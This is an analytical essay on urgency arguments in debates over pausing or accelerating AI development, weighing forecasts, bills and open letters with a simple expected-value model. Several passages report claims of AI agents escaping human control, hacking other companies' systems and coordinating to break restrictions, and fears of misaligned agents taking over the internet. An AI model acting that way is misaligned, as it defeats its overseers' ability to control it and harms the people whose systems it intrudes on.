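# Urgency Rhetoric in Arguments to Pause AI and to Speed It Up

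## What an appeal to a closing window is

Since 2023 some people have demanded that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) pause their work, and others have demanded that nobody force them to. Both camps often argue that the time in which action can still help is about to end, and that the usual process of deciding would take too long. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people have signed, asks laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of any system stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because "then we will lose our edge to China", Reuters reported in *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Two days earlier he had said on CNN that "China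 will overlap us", according to Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026).

Stripped down, the argument has four steps:

1. Something irreversible is coming.
2. Only action taken before it arrives can help.
3. Deliberation takes longer than the time left.
4. So act now.

Deliberation here means gathering evidence, hearing objections and deciding publicly, as normally happens before action. Neither the signers nor Johnson spelled out every step. The signers feared losing control of AI, which would be hard to undo. Johnson feared losing a lead, which a country can in principle win back, so his version needs a further reason to think the loss would be permanent. "Act" is also an odd word in his case, because it means that the companies should carry on with what they are already doing.

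An appeal to a closing window has the same form whether the emergency is real or false. A surgeon who wants consent for an operation tonight makes this appeal and may well be right. A salesman makes it too when he urges a customer to buy on the last day of a sale, though the sale will start again on Monday.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defends the claim about slow deliberation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Amodei writes that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at the big AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. He grants that governments often move slowly for good reasons, because their powers are grave. If so, skipping deliberation has drawbacks, and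 anyone who makes the argument has to show that they are worth accepting.

A demand to stop AI does not have to appeal to a closing window. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that development can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it, but it set no deadline.

### What people expect to arrive

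Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. GPT-4 was the frontier in March 2023, and today's frontier models are far more capable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) found that experts use two thresholds for superintelligence, with some comparing it to the brightest human minds and others to all of humanity combined. Forecast dates depend on which threshold is used. In a post the paper cites, Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human within about a year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. A forecast of when AI will reach some level, usually called a timeline, therefore means little unless the reader knows which level is meant.

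In the United States, "superintelligence" has recently gained a second, official meaning. In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order takes its definition from the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. That definition seems to include spam filters. People who warn that superintelligence is near are referring to the hypothetical technology.

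Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Holders of one, the dominance doctrine, expect the first country or company with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower everyone else. They reason that once AI does the work of building more capable AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, the leader's systems will improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead will keep growing. The leader can then use its AI to develop cyberattacks, missile defences and new weapons until it could disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. Strategists call this position a decisive strategic advantage.

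Believers in the extinction doctrine mostly accept that story about speed and power but disagree about control. They expect superintelligence to arrive before anyone knows how to make it do what its operators want, leading to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of people's work, perhaps nearly all of it, while states and markets survive in recognisable form. They range from cheerful to very gloomy, and most expect slower progress.

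When the window closes depends on which of these beliefs someone holds. For people who worry about dominance, it closes when a rival automates AI research first. For people who worry about extinction, it closes when anyone builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, so winning the race doesn't help. It is hard to find a window of this kind on the replacement view, because a country that starts late loses money and influence but can try to catch up.

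The estimates that Amadori and colleagues collected vary widely. On timelines, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a range of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng said AGI was many decades away. Estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, range from 0% for Yann LeCun to over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Amodei gave 10 to 25%, counting deliberate misuse. Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft a California AI safety bill, went from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. The paper lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, at 50% but also, in a footnote, at 10 to 20% within three decades. Estimates that vary this much are hard to treat as measurements, and all of them predate the rapid advances of 2026.

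The people who made the map also take a side. They work at ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, and at Conjecture, an AI company, and they end with their own urgency claim: "We must not delay until there is consensus that superintelligence is imminent." The map is still useful, partly because its footnotes quote the experts directly.

### Who makes the argument

Pause advocates want to halt the training of more capable systems, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. They disagree about how much to ask for. Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, explained in TIME in March 2023 that he had not signed the letter calling for a six-month pause because it asked for too little. In *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, ControlAI says superintelligence could arrive "within just a few years unless we act soon", and complains on the same page that the public has hardly discussed the matter.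 ControlAI therefore wants both a faster decision and a wider debate, and these aims conflict somewhat.

Accelerationists want companies to build AI faster or under fewer restraints. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, has ranked AI at least as high as electricity and microchips. The Trump administration leans this way. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-page White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" The same day, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology.

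Some developers warn about AI while building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives one timeline for AI's benefits and another for its dangers. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and notes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He proposes slowing the rate at which capabilities improve, without stopping development. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed the idea of a slowdown within a day of Amodei's first essay.

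Some critics reject these groups' shared premise, including Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticizing the manifestos of technology executives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and points out that the man calling for a slower race runs the company that is winning it. Karpf also objects to the status quo. He thinks a few unrestrained companies racing for market share are likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he wants someone outside the industry to regulate it.

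Many people fall between these groups. Johnson, for example, told NBC that "we have to put up some guardrails", and in Phifer (2026), *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, he also objects to an "emergency moratorium" because "it's got to be done right". He is arguing for deliberation there, though he appeals to a closing window elsewhere. Amodei, who appears under every heading in the paper on the three doctrines, signed the White House accord and called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the work as finished.

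### When waiting pays

Suppose a government can act today or deliberate for one more month. Let *p* be the chance that the window closes during that month, *L* the loss if it closes before the government has acted, and *G* the expected gain from the better decision that the extra month makes possible. Another month of deliberation pays if

*G* > *p* × *L*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that missing the window would mean a loss of 100 units and that the chance of it closing is 2% a month. The expected loss from waiting a month is then 2 units, so if a month of hearings and evidence would improve the decision by 5 units, the government should wait. If the chance is 10% a month instead, the expected loss is 10 units, and the same hearings no longer justify the delay, even though they are just as informative.

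The government has to repeat the test every month, because it usually learns more in the first weeks of thinking than in later ones. Say the first month is worth 8 units and each further month is worth half as much as the one before. If the window has a 2% chance of closing each month, the first month of waiting is worthwhile, the second is too (a gain of 4 against an expected loss of 2), and the third breaks even. At 10%, even the first month isn't worthwhile. So a window can really be closing and still leave time for a couple of months' thought. The risk adds up over longer delays. At 2% a month, the window has a 78% chance of still being open after a year, and at 10% it has a 28% chance.

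The chance that the window closes is the most obvious thing to dispute, and it depends directly on timelines. Someone who gives even odds that the window shuts within two years is in effect assuming a risk of about 2.8% a month, if the risk is steady. Even odds within twenty years come to about 0.3% a month. If both people would lose 100 units when the window shuts, the expected loss from a month's delay is nearly ten times larger for the first person than for the second. The window can also close before the disaster happens. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, put human extinction 10 to 20 years away, but his deadline is the irrecoverable loss of control, which he put only 1 to 5 years away.

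The size of the loss depends heavily on whether anyone can recover from it. Extinction is permanent, but falling behind China is permanent only if a lost lead can't be regained, which is true under the dominance doctrine and false under the replacement doctrine. Delayed cures are a different kind of loss. If AI would save lives, each month of delay is certain to mean some deaths that it would have prevented, whether or not any window ever closes. Those deaths should be counted separately, in addition to *p* × *L*.

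Amodei argues that more thinking gained a lot in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take and an early law could easily have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In terms of the test, *G*, the gain from more thinking, is large early on, when there is little evidence, and *p* has risen by the time the evidence comes in.

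Pause advocates can use the same inequality with the roles swapped. For them the rash act is training the next model, and a pause is the month of waiting. They want one quick decision so that slower ones can follow. Amodei asked of a pause in 2023, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thought the models of that period were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones, and compared the exercise to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models, however, could greatly reduce the danger. He has an interest here, since a pause in 2023 would also have bound his company. His question is still fair, and the signers had an answer. They proposed using the time to write shared safety rules and have outside experts audit them.

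A severe catastrophe does not by itself make a weak remedy urgent. *L* is the loss that acting in time would have prevented, which can be far less than the whole disaster if the action barely changes its probability. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units (another invented figure) and a pause cuts its probability from 30% to 20%, missing the window loses 100 units in expectation. If the pause cuts the probability only to 29%, missing the window loses 10 units, and even with a 10% chance each month that the window closes, another month of deliberation loses only 1.

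People who want AI stopped run into this problem too. *stop ai now*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that "the problem with a unilateral pause is that it expires", because a few months or years after the United States stops, others catch up and the race resumes. Martin describes the companies as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, each unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the others won't exploit it, and sees a fatalism in the industry that somebody will build the technology eventually. Amodei holds that the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and rejects the picture of a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If so, hurrying can raise the risk. Some believers in the extinction doctrine argue that competition between superpowers leads developers to cut corners on safety, in which case a government that speeds up because the window is closing makes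 it close sooner.

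## How calls to pause AI set a deadline

The 2023 letter published by the Future of Life Institute based its claim of urgency on a statement by OpenAI. The company had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The signers replied, "We agree. That point is now." They argued that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" and that nobody was planning for the results with enough care. They did not predict when a disaster would happen or when stronger AI would arrive.

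The letter, dated 22 March 2023, set the threshold at GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. Outsiders had to be able to verify the pause, and "all key actors" had to take part. If the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. People could go on using GPT-4, and most AI research could continue. But "more powerful than GPT-4" didn't specify how to measure power. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested using total training computation as a stand-in and pausing runs above some limit, which it didn't specify.

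The signers wanted safety rules written during the pause that would ensure any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, they wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research, among other things. No government could do all of that by September, and the institute admitted in the FAQ that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but it wrote that a pause could help to "channel the political will".

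In the same FAQ, the Future of Life Institute addressed the worry that other countries would catch up. It replied that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system and that six months "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" That is probably right, but as the admission about governance suggests, six months was also too short for much of the work that justified the pause. A pause could at least have got the work started, and the institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. There, scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. But those scientists weren't competing for customers, and the institute itself suspected that competition kept AI companies from stopping.

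The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else first saw it when asked to sign. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, and by 5 May there were 27,565. They included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and a few researchers at DeepMind, one of the laboratories that would have had to stop. Pranksters added some fake names, and some real signatories later qualified their support. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended.

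### When the six months ran out

No leading laboratory announced the pause the letter asked for, and no government imposed one. On 21 September 2023, a day before the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, accused the companies of "recklessly rushing" ahead and said that, for AI development, "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now".

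The review also lists encouraging developments since March. The European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, and the White House had called emergency meetings. The institute credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, but the timing of these events can't show how many of them the letter caused. The signatories who contributed statements disagreed about how well it had gone. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and pointed out that no new laws had passed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he had signed to make experts' fears known and see how people responded, and he found the results "mindblowing" even though no one had paused.

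The Future of Life Institute asked for audits, a register of large computing facilities, and licences that developers could get only by proving their systems safe, but it didn't set a new deadline. Several of its contributors still said there was little time left to act. Harari warned that people might lose control of the planet "within a few years", and Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* urged lawmakers to act "before it is too late".

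The fact that the deadline passed without disaster counts very little against the argument, because the date marked the end of a proposed pause and nobody had predicted a catastrophe for that September. Later events count more against the claim "That point is now." Laboratories went on to train far stronger models without the safety rules that the signers had demanded, and humanity has survived, so GPT-4 was probably not the last safe place to stop.

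The longer the world goes without a disaster, the stronger the evidence that the window is closing slowly. If the chance of it closing were a steady 10% a month, it would have had a 53% chance of lasting the six months to September 2023, so its survival until then would not have been surprising. But it would have had only about a 1% chance of lasting the 44 months to late 2026. At 2% a month, the chance of lasting that long is 41%. Someone who estimated 10% in 2023 should therefore have lowered that estimate by now, but there is little reason to revise an estimate of 2%.

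Pause advocates have two decent answers. One is that the risk rises as models improve, so the quiet years with weak models reveal little about the next few. They can cite a September 2026 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently acknowledged cases of their AI escaping human control and hacking into other companies' systems. The other answer is that the chance to prevent harm can pass years before anyone notices the harm. This is logically sound but dangerous to rely on, because it would excuse any number of missed dates. An advocate who uses it should tell the public what observation would show the fear to be mistaken.

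### From a fixed period to a condition

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the six-month limit from the start. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he allowed that such a moratorium was "better than no moratorium", but he wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs. He set no end date because he believed that the science was far behind and that an error with superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it and try again. If he was right that we are "not on course to be prepared in any reasonable time window", a six-month pause would change almost nothing.

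Two months later, in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement that asked for no specific measure. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The Center later said its aim was to establish a consensus about the risks. Heads of leading AI companies could sign the statement, and did, because it committed them to nothing in particular. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the most sweeping demand in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international treaty to stop work toward superintelligence and put powerful computing hardware under supervision.

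The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and drew support from a wide coalition. Five Nobel laureates were among the first 50,000 people to sign, and by August 2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as the 2023 letter had. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that the signers had not explained how a prohibition would work and that it would be hard to carry out. The writer Scott Alexander defended the statement, arguing that a public consensus gives people a reason to work out the details.

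Senator Bernie Sanders then tried to write some details into law. He introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored the plan in the House. The bill quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement in its findings. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers from the day it became law. A building counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI at scale, or if it draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Laboratories could keep training models in their existing data centers.

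Work could resume only after Congress had passed laws providing for federal approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses, and a share of AI's profits for the public. New data centers also could not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and would have to create union jobs and win the consent of the communities around them. Many of these conditions are unrelated to losing control of AI. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described the purpose as slowing AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Sanders told reporters he feared that Congress was "totally unprepared", Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Gizmodo called the bill's chances "pretty slim".

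Sanders went further on 3 September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent prohibition.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is close to the 2023 threshold, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

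The sponsors of the ban on superintelligence narrowed their definition of it within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely "match" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to AGI. The bill they introduced defines superintelligence as a system that can beat people at most tasks or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen.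 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

| Call | Trigger | Length | Condition for ending | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, letter, March 2023 | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | None beyond the date | Laboratories; governments if they failed to act |
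| Yudkowsky, article, March 2023 | Large training runs anywhere | Indefinite | None given | Governments, by force if necessary |
| Center for AI Safety, statement, May 2023 | None | None | None | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, book, 2025 | Work toward superintelligence anywhere | Indefinite | No date | Governments, under a treaty |
| Future of Life Institute, statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Open-ended | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | None named |
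| U.S. Senate, data-center bill, March 2026 | Building or upgrading an AI data center | Open-ended | New laws on AI safety, jobs, energy and more | Energy Department; Commerce Department for chip exports |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | Open-ended | New department staffed, with rules in place | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
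| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, prohibition | Superintelligence, or any one precursor trait | Permanent | None | Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The 2023 signers had already partly moved from a date to a condition. They asked for a pause of "at least" six months, and their letter also said that powerful AI should not be developed until people are confident that its effects will be good and its risks manageable. A condition fits that worry better than a date does. If the danger is that nobody knows how to control the technology, it makes little sense to resume just because six months have passed.

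But a condition also shifts the burden of proof. Training stays paused until someone shows that developers have met the condition, whereas after a fixed pause it resumes unless someone makes the case for an extension.

A mistaken halt can also do more harm the longer it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society loses 1 unit of benefit for each month development is halted. A needless six-month pause would lose 6 units and then end by itself. A halt that lasts until some condition is met would lose 120 units if that took ten years, and the losses from a permanent ban would grow until Congress repealed it. People can reasonably accept a hasty decision that will soon expire, but haste is much harder to justify when nobody can easily reverse the decision. An open-ended halt therefore needs either a far greater danger to justify it or more deliberation beforehand. Its advocates also can't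 answer worries about others catching up by saying that six months is too short.

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed Sanders and Casar's plan on the day they announced it because he thought a permanent ban by one country went too far. He had signed the 2023 letter and still thought a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting several years, might be necessary.

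Somebody also has to decide when the condition holds. The 2025 statement requires "broad scientific consensus" but doesn't specify how broad. Experts are so far apart on p(doom) that a strict reading could keep the prohibition in force for decades. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill could end too soon, because it lasts only until a department has staff and rules, whether or not anyone has learned to control AI. A president who disliked the pause could hurry the department into issuing weak rules.

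Today's AI may already have set off a trigger based on what AI can do. The first precursor trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves say today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A single trait is enough, so by the sponsors' description the bill would outlaw systems that laboratories already run. The sponsors may want that, but then the urgency claim has to justify a ban on current frontier AI. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone and hoped that some Republicans would back it.

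AI companies have made conditional promises of their own. According to a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling" of its models if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta later said similar things. Such a promise doesn't require a forecast, but someone has to notice in time that the condition has been met. Sanders's office also says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet by themselves and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out.

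### Whether a pause would backfire

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, published *‘Pausing AI’ is bad policy and worse politics* a week after the data-center bill. He addresses readers who care about catastrophic risk above all else and argues that they should oppose a pause too.

Leicht's policy argument starts from the view that AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Several private companies share the lead, so no monopolist or government controls the technology, and democracies hold most of the supply chain. He also thinks that scarce computing power keeps progress gradual. He expects that if the United States stopped alone, chips, money and talent would move to another country, where American voters would have no say. Sanders's data-center bill tries to prevent this by banning chip exports to countries without comparable laws, but Leicht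 replies that supply chains move over time and that plenty of chips are already abroad. A pause would therefore need an enforceable treaty, and the industry could still move to a single country that refused to join.

Pause advocates mostly agree that a pause needs a treaty. Leicht's distinctive point is that politicians would probably pass a moratorium at home first and leave the treaty for later. He expects this because a domestic moratorium is popular with several groups and can be ready before the presidential primaries, while a treaty takes years. The result would be a moratorium without a treaty, which even advocates consider harmful. The election thus sets its own deadline, which would cut short the deliberation that a pause is supposed to protect.

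The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced six months later, follows the order he predicted. Its sponsors would have the new department pursue international agreements, but the domestic pause wouldn't wait for them. Roll Call reports that Casar answered people who reject a domestic pause without a treaty by saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't explain how to stop the work from moving abroad.

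Leicht observes that the idea appeals to the left and right edges of Congress, including Sanders and the Republican Josh Hawley, and that such alliances rarely get the 60 votes a bill usually needs in the Senate. He reports that some advocates reply that they are preparing for a "warning shot", a frightening near miss after which Congress would want a plan ready to pass. Others hope to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians treat as respectable, so that milder proposals look moderate beside a pause. Leicht answers that this works only if moderates want a milder version of the same thing. Within hours of the data-center bill, moderate Democrats were calling it "idiocy" and "China First".

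The advocates have fared better since then than he expected. By September, leaders of AI companies were asking for restraint. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", much as a friendly moderate would. It is hard to know whether the radical proposals helped, and the summer's escaped agents may have helped more.

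Leicht also makes an understated urgency claim. He calls the present course "highly volatile" and fears that its advantages would not return after a stop, so he treats a pause as the irreversible step. He would instead start with transparency rules, safety reports and whistleblower protections, then build up independent auditing, and only then add narrow laws to fix the faults auditors find. He thinks this could be in place "within months to years". For someone who expects AI to slip out of control within two years, the narrow laws could easily come too late.

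## The forecasts behind the pause deadline

Whether Leicht's programme would be ready in time depends on estimates of when dangerous AI will arrive, how likely a catastrophe is if it arrives before anyone has prepared, and how long preparation takes. If preparation takes ten years, someone who expects dangerous AI in five years needs to delay it by at least another five, while someone who expects it in thirty can prepare during ordinary development without a pause. The two can disagree about the need for a pause even if they agree completely about how bad the catastrophe would be.

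### When dangerous AI might arrive

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outdo people, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the 69-year gap comes from the wording. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the forecast from a similar survey in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

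The Forecasting Research Institute asked a more exact question in a newer survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May. The median expert put AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, put it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panelists were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Forecasts of a panel's future verdict are easy to misreport, and a commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for correcting an earlier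 report after an error of this kind.

This test is demanding, and not quite the right one for deciding on a pause. It excludes any system that a company keeps to itself, however capable, and any system that surpasses everyone at AI research and hacking but is mediocre at tax advice. Pause advocates worry about such systems, so they can accept 2050 as a fair answer to the institute's question and still expect danger much sooner.

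A median of 2050 is also consistent with AGI coming earlier. The median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of coming by 2039 if it comes this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it comes at all gives a 20% chance by 2039. Spread evenly over the 13 years from 2026, that is about 1.5 percentage points a year, or 8% within five years. If the yearly chance instead starts at zero and climbs steadily, the chance within five years is about 3%.

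The median forecast may also be the wrong one to plan around. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts. If eight out of ten experts gave a 3% chance of AGI within five years and the other two gave 50%, the median would be 3%, but the average would be over 12%. A government that can't tell which experts are right should probably plan for something nearer the average.

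An 8% chance within five years is a good reason to start preparing but a poor reason to skip a month of hearings. The chance averages only about 0.13% a month, so the expected harm from a month's wait is about 0.13% of the harm that closing the window would do. To justify acting before the hearings, someone would need to expect a much shorter timeline.

### AI 2027 and the speed-up inside the laboratories

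The best-known short timeline is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Eli Lifland and three other authors in April 2025. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. In one ending the AI wipes out humanity, and in the other the developers slow down in time to keep control. The scenario gives definite dates because it is written as a story, but several of its authors had median forecasts later than 2027.

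Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their timelines later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). Their project's mid-year update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reported slightly shorter timelines still. One milestone the project forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. All the forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 made it earlier. Revising a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but a law that took its deadline from one of these forecasts could have been out of date before Congress voted.

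Some of the new evidence comes from the AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic's own models did the rating. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March and reports that Claude wasn't working fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. The trend can't continue for long, because if the share kept multiplying at the same rate, it would pass 100% within another three months.

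A larger share of the work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks examining the speed-up itself. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

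Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Someone who gave that a 50% chance would be assuming a risk of about 5.6% a month, over forty times the expert panel's figure (though that figure is for a different event). At that rate, a month of hearings would carry a substantial risk.

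The acceleration may not compound. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as counts of code and experiments. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, though its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says they might have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. So the evidence for a short timeline is mostly about speed, and a reader still needs an estimate of the danger.

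### How people arrive at p(doom)

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon warned that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also judged current models to be low-risk, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

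Hubinger offered this as a personal view in a social media post, but he named an outcome and a time period, which many people who give a p(doom) don't. The same number can refer to different outcomes, because some people count only extinction and others include permanent disempowerment. Amodei also includes deliberate misuse in his figure.

A p(doom) also differs from the chance of catastrophe if dangerous AI arrives before anyone has prepared, which is the figure the pause argument depends on. Hubinger's 10% covers the whole decade, including the possibility that no superintelligence arrives. If he put the chance of its arrival at 50% (an invented figure) and expected no extinction without it, his estimate would imply at least a 20% chance of extinction once it had arrived. Multiplying his 10% by the chance of arrival would count that chance twice. A p(doom) also includes a guess about how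 people will respond, so someone who is confident that governments will step in can give a low number while thinking the technology extremely dangerous.

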